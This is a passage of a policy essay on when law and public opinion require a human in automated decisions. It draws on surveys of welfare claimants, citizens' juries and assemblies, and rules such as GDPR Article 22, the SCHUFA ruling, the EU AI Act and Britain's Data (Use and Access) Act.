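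In the more recent *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked people in Britain whether a public servant or an AI program should handle applications for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Answers ran from 0, definitely a public servant, to 100, definitely the AI. When the two were equally fast and accurate, the average answer was 45.4, a slight preference for the public servant.

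The office can deal with mistaken beliefs by publishing audited error rates before it asks people what they want. It has little reason to follow a preference that disappears when people see the figures. But some of the preference remains, as it did in the hiring experiment.

Mistaken beliefs can also have real effects. Dong and colleagues warn that people may not apply for benefits if they fear that software will wrongly flag them for fraud. If this fear keeps 300 eligible families from applying, they lose the money even if the software would have approved them all. Involving a caseworker might persuade them to apply. Better information might also work and would cost less. The office shouldn't reassure them with a caseworker who decides nothing, because they would then falsely believe that a person had a say in the decision.

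### Preferences that may fade

Coglianese expects people to demand human decisions less as they get used to automation. Norwegian evidence partly supports this. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025) describes a research project that has tracked Norwegian opinion since 2018. Citizens' knowledge of AI and their support for its use in public services have both grown. Opinion moved the other way in the Swiss and American surveys described earlier, so familiarity doesn't reliably make people more willing to do without a human.

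Even if the preference fades, the office can respect it now and set a date to ask again. Keeping the caseworkers would also be an easier mistake to correct than dismissing them. The office can move them to other work within months if the public stops caring about them, but if it dismisses them and the public wants them back, it has to train people for a job that nobody has been doing. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this problem dependency. As an agency loses human expertise, it becomes less able to take back a task it has handed to AI. That is a reason to automate gradually, but it wouldn't justify keeping every caseworker forever.

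The fact that people use automated systems also doesn't show that they have accepted them. Job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues gave AI hiring an average of 2.85 for legitimacy on a five-point scale, but averaged 3.24 for willingness to apply to employers that used it. Someone who needs a job may apply to a company whose methods she dislikes, and a benefit claimant can't apply to a different government.

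### Preferences that depend on the question

The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports an experiment with 11,000 people in eight European countries, including Britain, Germany and Poland. Participants rated how likely they would be to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters when applying for a public-sector job. Half, chosen at random, rated AI first, and the rest rated humans first.

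People viewed AI recruiters more favorably when they had just thought about human bias, and those who thought about AI first became more critical of human recruiters. Only the order of the questions differed. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns that people who want the public to accept AI may talk about the failings of human officials instead of showing that a particular system is fair.

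Descriptions of AI also affect opinion. Wuttke and colleagues gave people in Britain short accounts of tax, welfare and bail services run either by humans or with AI. Accounts that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the accounts stressed that AI decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both fell sharply.

Small changes in wording can matter too. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology, 45.4% chose AI and 27.2% chose humans for help with everyday administrative decisions. But people consistently rejected AI that would fully replace human decision-making. Politicians on either side of a debate about automation could therefore cite the same survey.

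These results are a good reason to distrust any single poll, but they don't show that people have no real preference. The Exeter experiment measured how much discrimination people expected, not who they wanted to make the decisions, so it can't show that reordering the questions would turn a majority for human involvement into a minority.

Lobel is right that an office should compare its software with the people it would replace. But the comparison misleads when respondents get a general reminder about human bias instead of evidence about the office's own caseworkers and software. To get an honest answer, the office could give respondents the error rates for both, vary the order of the questions, and publish the results for each order.

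### When the majority doesn't bear the result

The choice doesn't affect everyone equally. Most voters aren't claiming benefits, so a majority could choose fast software with little risk to themselves.

Dong and colleagues tested whether this matters in three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two, participants compared a public servant with an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more applicants. For example, the program might decide a week sooner but with 5% more false rejections. Across all the questions, Americans would accept an extra 2.4 percentage points of false rejections for each week saved, and the British 5.

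Some participants answered for themselves, while others guessed how a member of the other group would answer. In Britain, the researchers paid a small bonus for each guess within five points of the other group's average. The table gives the averages on the 0-to-100 scale.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| How much less willing claimants were to let AI decide | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
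| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The American non-claimants' guesses about claimants' views were 6.4 points too high. This error was slightly larger than the actual difference between the two groups, so they would have done about as well by assuming that claimants agreed with them. The British non-claimants, who earned money for accurate guesses, allowed for only about 1.5 of the 5.7 points separating them from claimants. The researchers found no credible evidence that guesses were more accurate among non-claimants who knew a claimant, had claimed another benefit, or expected to claim one soon.

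A poll of the whole public would hide the disagreement between claimants and non-claimants. If a fifth of respondents are claimants and the two groups' averages differ by 5.9 points, the overall average is 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants' average.

The third study asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy, so claimants may care about something else that non-claimants don't recognise. But claimants also misjudged how much non-claimants cared about accuracy. The evidence that claimants understand the other group better is strongest in Britain and fairly weak elsewhere. The evidence that claimants are warier of AI is stronger, although the difference is a modest six points in a hundred.

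Other people pay for the caseworkers, so claimants shouldn't necessarily decide alone. A fairer arrangement might let the whole public set the budget for human review and give claimants a large say in how the office spends it. The office would have to ask claimants directly, because well-meaning people who try to speak for them often guess wrong.

The office also shouldn't assume that a right of appeal will satisfy people who want a caseworker from the start. Dong and colleagues told some of the British participants that a claimant could appeal to a public servant. Those participants believed this, but it made no detectable difference to their preferences. Job seekers in the hiring experiment did value a right of appeal, so how much people value one may depend on the setting or on how researchers ask.

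### Society in the loop

A human in the loop judges particular cases. In *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist and one of Dong's co-authors, proposed that society as a whole should also have a way to decide what automated systems are for and which trade-offs they make. He wanted institutions that would let people "program, debug, and monitor the algorithmic social contract".

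*Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), a review that discusses society in the loop, gives the example of a self-driving car feature that makes pedestrians safer but passengers less safe. People with a stake in the outcome could negotiate or vote on whether to allow it. At the benefits office, society in the loop would mean that the public decides how many wrong refusals to accept in exchange for faster answers, and which claimants should get a human decision. The public might decide that nobody needs one, so a system can have society in the loop without having a human reviewer. An office could also have a person review every claim without the public ever having had a say.

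Rahwan's idea doesn't settle how the public should choose. The table compares five ways.

| Method | Who chooses | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | A large sample of the public | Covers many people cheaply | Quick answers that depend on wording |
| Citizens' deliberation | A small group, often selected at random | Gives people evidence and time to think | Usually only advises |
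| Legislation | Elected representatives | Binds the office and can pay for reviewers | Slow to change |
| Individual opt-out | Each decision subject | Lets people who disagree get different things | Helps only those who know about it and can use it |
| Agency justification and public review | An agency proposes, and the public or elected members approve | Concerns a particular system and the evidence about it | The people most affected may not take part |

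A government can't simply rely on survey results from abroad. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies of how fair people think algorithmic decisions are. Of these, 23 came from the United States and only one each from South Korea and China.

Legislators have the authority to decide, but they may not share their voters' views. fAIrgov describes a Norwegian survey in which 1,898 elected representatives were more positive about AI in public services than 4,206 citizens were. The 2,979 public administrators, who would run the systems, were the most positive. If administrators draft the proposals and representatives approve them, they could easily overlook citizens' doubts.

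An opt-out avoids much of the conflict between majorities and minorities. A claimant who wants a caseworker can have one, and another who has met hostile officials can keep the software. Wang and colleagues observe that applicants can use an opt-out or an appeal themselves, unlike a general requirement for oversight. But an opt-out may exist only on paper. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to tell applicants how to request a different process, but its rules don't oblige employers to provide one. Even a real opt-out requires a public decision about how many caseworkers to pay for and how long people who choose them should wait.

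### What people decided after deliberating

Deliberation gives members of the public information, time and the chance to question experts before they reach a view. The RSA (2019), a British charity, worked with the AI company DeepMind to hold a citizens' jury on automated decisions. Outside facilitators ran the sessions, which took three and a half days spread over several months.

The jurors concluded that AI should make decisions only with some human oversight. According to the RSA, they thought AI lacked the emotional depth to treat patients as whole people. In recruitment, they worried nobody could explain the decisions, and they wanted an outside body to set and enforce rules for employers. Some of these reasons depend on what the technology can do. A system that explained its decisions well would remove much of the worry about recruitment, while a patient might still want empathy from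 a person. "Some human oversight" also leaves open whether the person should make each decision, hear appeals or check a sample.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions since. In November 2025, a citizens' assembly of 40 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland made 20 proposals. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* summarises them as centring on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. In a Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab forum on AI agents, participants were cautious about medical and financial uses but open to them with safeguards, such as having the user approve an action before the agent completes it.

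Deliberation can also make people more favourable to automation. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Deliberative Poll in Norway. This type of poll measures opinions before and after discussion and compares them with those of a control group. Participants gave their views on using AI to settle refugees, to choose which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and to decide on parole.

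The study's supplementary material describes the two events, held in June and September 2022. Participants read about the topic, discussed it in small groups, and voted on which questions to put to a panel of experts. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, support among the 118 people who deliberated rose from 3.6 to 4.5 for parole and from 4.3 to 5.2 for each of the other uses. Opinions in the control group of 89 hardly changed.

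The Norwegian result doesn't contradict the British jury. The researchers asked whether the authorities should be open to using AI, not whether a person should still make the final decision, so someone could support both. The result also shows that considered opinions can differ from first reactions, at least among people willing to spend a day on the subject. The researchers recruited 207 people, fewer than 1% of a random sample of about 24,000. Of those who took part, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of the whole sample.

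Organisers also choose the reading and the experts, so deliberation doesn't remove the problem of framing. They can reduce it by letting critics and supporters of a system check the material before participants see it. For a decision about benefits, they should also recruit extra claimants, because a random group of 40 might include only a handful.

A deliberating group can give more useful advice if it considers a particular system. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked members of the public to weigh the benefits and risks of specific AI tools, then turned their answers into an advisory label for public-sector staff. Staff can still ignore this advice, which is a drawback of most public deliberation.

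### Justify first, then ask for approval

Green thinks laws rely too much on the person who reviews each decision. He would move the main safeguard to the point where an agency decides whether to use an algorithm at all. For high-stakes decisions, he proposes a two-stage process that would bind the agency, which he calls institutional oversight.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify its plan. It must show that the plan doesn't cross a "red line" by using an algorithm for something governments should never use one for, however accurate it is. Green gives facial recognition by the police as an example. The agency must then show how much individual judgement the decision needs, and whether tests have found the algorithm to be accurate, fair and open to inspection.

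Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most or all of the decisions that need little judgement, such as applying a fixed income limit at the benefits office. Where a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, such as using well-tested software to help judge whether a claimant had a good reason for being late, people should stay in charge unless careful research shows that the algorithm helps them.

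If the plan includes human reviewers, the agency must have evidence that they can do the job. Green suggests testing the arrangement first on ordinary people, which is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners. After launch, the agency would track how staff used the system, for instance by checking whether they overrode it more often for one racial group than for another.

The second stage is democratic review. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance on surveillance technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires a city department to publish a report on the technology it wants to use, discuss the report at an open City Council meeting, and get the council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he would adapt notice-and-comment, an American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment, and explains how the final rule responds to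 the comments. Courts can then examine whether the agency took the comments seriously.

Green designed the process mainly to stop agencies from using reviewers as an excuse for bad software, so it needs an additional step for human roles that people want for other reasons. The first stage tests whether oversight improves decisions, usually meaning their accuracy or fairness. An agency that kept a caseworker only out of respect for claimants would fail that test, even if she did what the public wanted. The agency's report should therefore also state any purpose besides accuracy, what it would cost, and how the agency would check that the person fulfils it.

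The benefits office could put three options to Parliament or a council: let software decide every claim, have caseworkers decide the 200 hardship cases for £3,000 a month, or have them review all 10,000 claims for £30,000 a month, with about 50 more wrong decisions. The office's report would give claimants' views separately from everyone else's. Members would have to defend the extra mistakes if they voted for universal review, or explain to the 200 families why no person would consider their cases if they voted for software alone.

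This process could fail in the same way as human review if a council approves every report without reading it, like a caseworker who signs every refusal. Claimants with the most at stake may also have the least time to comment. Green accepts that robust public participation is still an unsolved problem. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a recommendation for a permanent British citizens' assembly on AI. Such an assembly could help by examining these reports regularly and revisiting earlier choices when the software improves or the public changes its mind.

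## How laws assign the human role

Suppose a bank in London and a bank in Paris buy the same software to decide on loans, and a delivery company in Paris buys a version of it to decide which couriers to dismiss. The London bank can usually let the software refuse applicants without special permission. The Paris bank can do so only under one of three legal exceptions. EU law requires the delivery company to have a person make every dismissal decision. If the software is equally accurate in all three places, accuracy can't explain why the human role differs.

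This suggests, but does not prove, that the human role is at least partly a social choice. Lawmakers may disagree about how accurate software is, or may simply have copied an older statute. The exceptions they allow are better evidence. If lawmakers required human involvement only to prevent mistakes, they would presumably exempt organisations whose software makes fewer mistakes than people do. None of the main European rules has such an exemption.

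### Contesting, opting out and barring the machine

A right to a human decision takes three main forms. The law may let people appeal an automated decision to a person, let them opt out of automation in advance, or bar machines from making the decision at all.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR is an example of a right to contest. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent to automate an important decision about someone, that person can "obtain human intervention", give their point of view and challenge the result. The software still decides first, and the person has to ask if they want a human to intervene.

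From January 2027, California will let consumers opt out of some automated decisions. The rules, which the state's privacy regulator adopted in 2025, apply to businesses that use software in place of human judgement for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and health care. A business won't have to offer the opt-out if consumers can appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. An employer can also refuse an opt-out from software that only assesses whether applicants can do the job, provided that the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

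The hiring exception makes the human role depend on how well the software performs, which makes sense if people are there only to prevent errors. The appeal exception treats contesting a decision and opting out of automation as substitutes, but the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued each separately. Some people would rather avoid an automated refusal than contest one.

California's regulator got its power to write these rules from Proposition 24, a privacy law that voters approved in 2020. The public rarely consents to a human role this directly, but voters had to accept or reject a long law as a whole, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought about automated decisions.

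The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. Under Article 10(5), any decision that restricts, suspends or ends a worker's contract or account, or does the worker equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

These forms would give human decisions to very different numbers of people. Suppose the benefits office's software refuses 2,000 of its 10,000 claims. If 300 of the refused claimants would contest the result, a right to contest would bring those 300 cases to a caseworker. If 500 of all the claimants would opt out in advance, an opt-out would bring 500. A ban on automated refusals would bring all 2,000, including those of people too ill or too frightened to ask.

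The rules also differ in whether people can waive the protection. A claimant can decide not to contest a refusal, but a courier can't agree to let an app dismiss him. The courier's case fits the strong dignitary argument that a human decision matters even to someone who doesn't want one. It also fits the practical worry that couriers who need work would sign whatever terms they were given.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

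Article 22 of the GDPR gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the regulation, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

The three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation can use sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or ethnic origin, for these decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and must have safeguards in place.

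Article 22(3) guarantees human intervention only for decisions that rely on a contract or consent. A benefits office usually relies on an authorising law instead. That law must contain "suitable measures" to protect claimants, but Article 22 doesn't require those measures to include a caseworker. Recital 71 mentions a right to human intervention "in any case", but recitals help courts interpret the articles and don't create duties by themselves. Families who depend on the state for food and rent may therefore have a weaker guarantee of human intervention than people who apply for a credit card.

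Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR creates a right that people must invoke or a ban that applies automatically. If it were only a right, an office could automate every decision until somebody objected, but a ban would make this illegal even if nobody complained. In its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a ban in principle.

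### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only general information. It argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend.

The Court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation of the score from either company, because the bank couldn't explain it and SCHUFA, which could, denied having made a decision.

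After SCHUFA, an organisation can't escape Article 22 just by splitting the work between a company that scores people and an employee who acts on the scores. EU data protection regulators had already warned in 2018 that organisations can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". At the benefits office, a contractor that sold fraud scores would be making automated decisions if caseworkers refused almost everyone with a score above 80, even though a caseworker signed each refusal. (The ruling concerned credit and contracts, so this assumes that courts would extend it to benefits.)

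The Court didn't set a threshold for "strongly". A high rate of agreement with the score wouldn't prove that a caseworker relied strongly on it, because a careful caseworker will also agree with an accurate score most of the time. A contractor that sells scores to 50 offices may not know how each one uses them, so its legal duties depend on behaviour it can't easily observe.

Recital 71 suggests that human intervention under Article 22 is meant to give people a say and somebody who answers to them. To minimise errors and prevent discrimination, organisations are expected to use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and technical and organisational measures. The recital lists human intervention separately, with the rights to give a point of view, get an explanation and challenge the decision. It does not mention dignity, although the French law behind Article 22 grew partly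 out of concern for it.

The Court also relied on accuracy in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French rules under which telecom companies automatically analysed traffic and location data for signs of terrorism. Because such analysis necessarily involves "some margin of error", the Court required a person to re-examine every positive result before the authorities acted against anyone.

People also make errors, so a system's margin of error can't justify human review of automated decisions in general. It is a good reason in this case because terrorists are rare. Suppose a system scans 10 million people, correctly flags all 100 who are planning an attack, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It flags about 10,100 people, and about 99% of them are not planning an attack. By the break-even condition, almost any reviewer would reduce the number of mistakes, though the authorities would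 also care a great deal about any of the 100 whom the reviewer wrongly cleared.

### Systems people can oversee, and decisions people must make

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) gives people a looser role, requiring companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act counts AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so if the benefits office's software used AI, its supplier would have to design it this way. Another article would also require the office to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

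Neither article requires a person to make or approve each decision. The office could have one caseworker on the loop, with a good screen and a stop button, while the software refused 2,000 claims a month. A rule like the Platform Work Directive's would bar the software from refusing anyone, however good the caseworker's screen was.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must usually confirm it separately. If each spots 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they spot 64%, because a false match gets through only when both miss it (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%). If each wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, together they reject almost 10%. But if both trust the system too much, their mistakes won't be independent, and the improvement may be much smaller.

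Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise "risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". This is mostly an instrumental reason, although it covers more than error rates. The Act also gives other reasons. Article 1 includes the aim of promoting the use of "trustworthy" AI, an appeal to public trust, and one recital describes human oversight as part of respecting dignity and autonomy. Another recital states that final decisions in court must remain "a human-driven activity" but gives no reason.

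These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the December 2027 date for every system on the Act's main high-risk list, which includes public benefits.

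The Platform Work Directive lists accountability among its aims, along with transparency, fairness and safety. It also addresses a problem that Article 14 leaves open. Reviewers may agree with the software because they fear being punished for disagreeing, so the directive bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining staff for overseeing their systems, including for overriding automated decisions. But the directive's Article 10(5) doesn't define what it means for a human to take a decision. A manager who confirmed 300 dismissals an hour might appear to comply, so courts will probably have to decide whether the directive requires more than formal approval.

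### Britain's new default

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, so for several years British and EU law had the same Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

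A British organisation no longer needs a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent before it automates a significant decision. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it, and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data. An office that automatically assesses disability claims from medical records would need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or authorising law. Organisations also can't automate decisions that depend on a new legal ground for using personal data, called recognised legitimate interests.

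The British change may make little difference to borrowers, because a bank in Paris that relies on the contract exception has to offer much the same safeguards. It matters more to job applicants, because an EU employer will often struggle to show that it needs to reject people automatically, and consent is doubtful when the applicant needs the job. A British employer can now reject applicants automatically, then provide human review if they object.

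The Act sets different standards of human involvement for different organisations. For most, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can specify what counts as meaningful through regulations that Parliament must approve. The police can avoid telling a suspect about an automated decision and hearing his side for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. That review might correct a mistake, but the suspect can't take part in it and may never know it happened.

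The intelligence services have the easiest standard to meet. Their process counts as entirely automated only if it lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who had that opportunity but never used it would apparently satisfy the standard, although in a benefits office she would be a token reviewer. Parliament seems to have weighed secrecy and speed against the interests of the decision subject and set a different standard for each kind of organisation, as nothing about the technology explains the differences.

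British Acts have no recitals, and the new articles include no reason for the change, so it is hard to tell whether lawmakers thought software had become more accurate, thought the old rule cost too much, or valued human decisions less than before.

### The pending change in Europe

Article 22 may change in the EU too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Its version of Article 22 listed when organisations may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection regulators also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

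Member states then moved back towards the existing text. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise draft from April, keeps the prohibition and its three exceptions. But the draft also includes a recital under which automation can be "necessary" for the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A further Council draft from May contains the same clarification.

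That recital could matter more than the fight over the article's wording. If "necessary" has its ordinary meaning, a bank whose staff can assess loans by hand can't easily claim that it needs software to assess them. With the recital it could make that claim, and the prohibition would then restrict very few lenders.

EU member states announced on 21 October that they had agreed on a position for the whole package (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should settle its own position in February, according to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations between the Council and Parliament can start only after that, so the current Article 22 still applies.

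### A ban that doesn't depend on accuracy

A 2022 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court sets one of the clearest rules. Judges may use AI for help, but it may not replace them, however advanced it becomes. Judges must make the rulings and bear responsibility for them. Outside the courts, China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) works more like an opt-out, letting people refuse a decision that greatly affects them if automation alone produced it.

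A ban that applies however good the technology becomes can't be justified by the machine's current error rate. The stated reason is accountability, but this may not be the kind of accountability that Tasioulas values. A judge may have to answer to her superiors for a ruling without having to answer to the defendant. Governments with very different ideas of what courts are for can therefore agree that a human should judge.

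| Rule | What a person must do | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Intervene on request where a contract or consent permits automation | A say for the decision subject, and accountability |
| *La Quadrature du Net* | Re-examine every positive result before anyone acts on it | Accuracy |
| AI Act Article 14 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Safety and rights, with dignity and public trust mentioned elsewhere |
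| Platform Work Directive Article 10(5) | Make every decision to dismiss or suspend a worker | Accountability, among other aims |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Intervene on request | None in the Act |
| California's rules | Decide for those who opt out, or hear appeals | People's control over their personal information |
| China's rule for courts | Decide every case | Accountability |

Accuracy is the main stated reason for only one of these rules, although the AI Act treats it as part of safety. Stated reasons may not be lawmakers' real ones, since a preamble may cite accountability when the aim is to protect jobs. But lawmakers would have had little reason to hide a technical need if that were their real motive.

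### Adams-Prassl's case against a general right

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, thinks a general right to a human decision is a mistake. The abstract of his paper *The Right to a Human Decision* considers the possible purposes of the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts". Huq reached a similar conclusion about the moral arguments, but Adams-Prassl is more concerned with what the legal rule does in practice.

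Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, argues that the right response to automation differs between the fields Article 22 covers, which include consumer finance, health care, public services and employment. He expects any universal rule to be too general for courts to apply consistently, too detailed to make sense everywhere, or both. Regulators and courts in different member states have contradicted each other even on when a decision is "solely" automated, and he thinks the SCHUFA ruling only added to the confusion.

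He says the problem arose because lawmakers misunderstood research on humans in the loop. Citing the MABA-MABA trap, he argues that the research doesn't support a general ban even if one accepts the lawmakers' goals.

The evidence on accuracy supports him. Reviewers often introduce more errors than they correct, and Article 22 doesn't distinguish the cases where they help from those where they don't. His argument about dignity is weaker. If a caseworker approves refusals without reading them, the right has failed to secure respect for claimants, but this may show only that the office has broken the rule or that regulators don't enforce it. It doesn't show that claimants would gain nothing from a careful human decision.

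Adams-Prassl would replace the general right with bans on automating particular decisions, such as dismissals, and with people in three other places:

- **Before the loop**, those whom a system will affect help to shape it. At the benefits office, claimants could help decide which evidence of hardship the software should consider.
- **After the loop**, people can challenge individual decisions. A claimant could ask for an explanation of her refusal and have a caseworker review it.
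- **Above the loop**, people regularly examine a system's overall effects. An auditor could check whether the software refuses disabled claimants more often than others with the same income.

Adams-Prassl and four colleagues applied these ideas to the workplace in a 2023 blueprint, which would give workers rights to information and consultation before an employer introduces a system. One of their examples shows a harm that human review may not prevent. The American grocery chain Whole Foods used software to predict union activity in hundreds of its stores and gave each store a risk score. If a company closed a store because of such a score, a human manager would probably make the final decision, and the GDPR might not apply at all if the data didn't identify any individual. The blueprint would ban employers from collecting data to predict union activity, whoever makes the decision.

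### The case for keeping a general right

The best reason to keep a general right is that specific rules arrive late. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, the EU adopted it in October 2024, and member states had until December 2026 to apply it. During those five years, apps might have dismissed thousands of couriers in countries without their own rules, where Article 22 was the couriers' main protection. A general right also covers uses of software that no legislator has thought of yet.

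Specific rules may also favour people with political influence. Couriers and drivers had unions, lawyers and sympathetic newspapers. Benefit claimants are often less organised, and Dong and colleagues found that other people misjudge what claimants want. If each group had to persuade a legislature that decisions about it deserved human review, the groups that most needed the protection might get it last.

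Vagueness is a weaker objection than it seems, because courts apply general standards in other areas. Negligence law requires reasonable care from surgeons, drivers and builders, and judges have worked out what that means for each over many cases. Adams-Prassl could reply that judges have had plenty of time to do the same here. The EU first adopted the right in 1995, and its highest court didn't issue a major ruling on it until SCHUFA, 28 years later. One reason may be that people rarely sue over an automated refusal, often because they don't know that a machine made it. But his own proposals for challenging decisions after the loop would have the same problem.

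Those proposals are also closer to Article 22 than his conclusion suggests, because Article 22(3) mainly provides a right to have a person review a decision afterwards. The dispute is over whether the law should also prohibit significant automated decisions unless an exception applies.

A prohibition on automated decisions makes the organisation justify automation before it starts, while a right to contest leaves each claimant to object afterwards. The prohibition therefore better protects people who won't object. But it also covers decisions where a human may be less accurate and add little of value to anyone, and the exceptions for those cases can be broad enough to exempt serious decisions too. A general right to contest seems easier to defend, because it uses caseworkers' time only on people who want it and can bring in facts that the software lacked. It would still need a shorter list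 of decisions that a person must make even if nobody asks, for those who can't or won't contest them.

Britain has dropped the general prohibition on solely automated decisions but kept the right to contest them, while the EU still has both. Regulators in both places could begin to measure the prohibition's effect by counting automated refusals, objections and reversals at similar banks and employers. They would need to account for other differences between Britain and the EU, and to start before the EU changes its rule.
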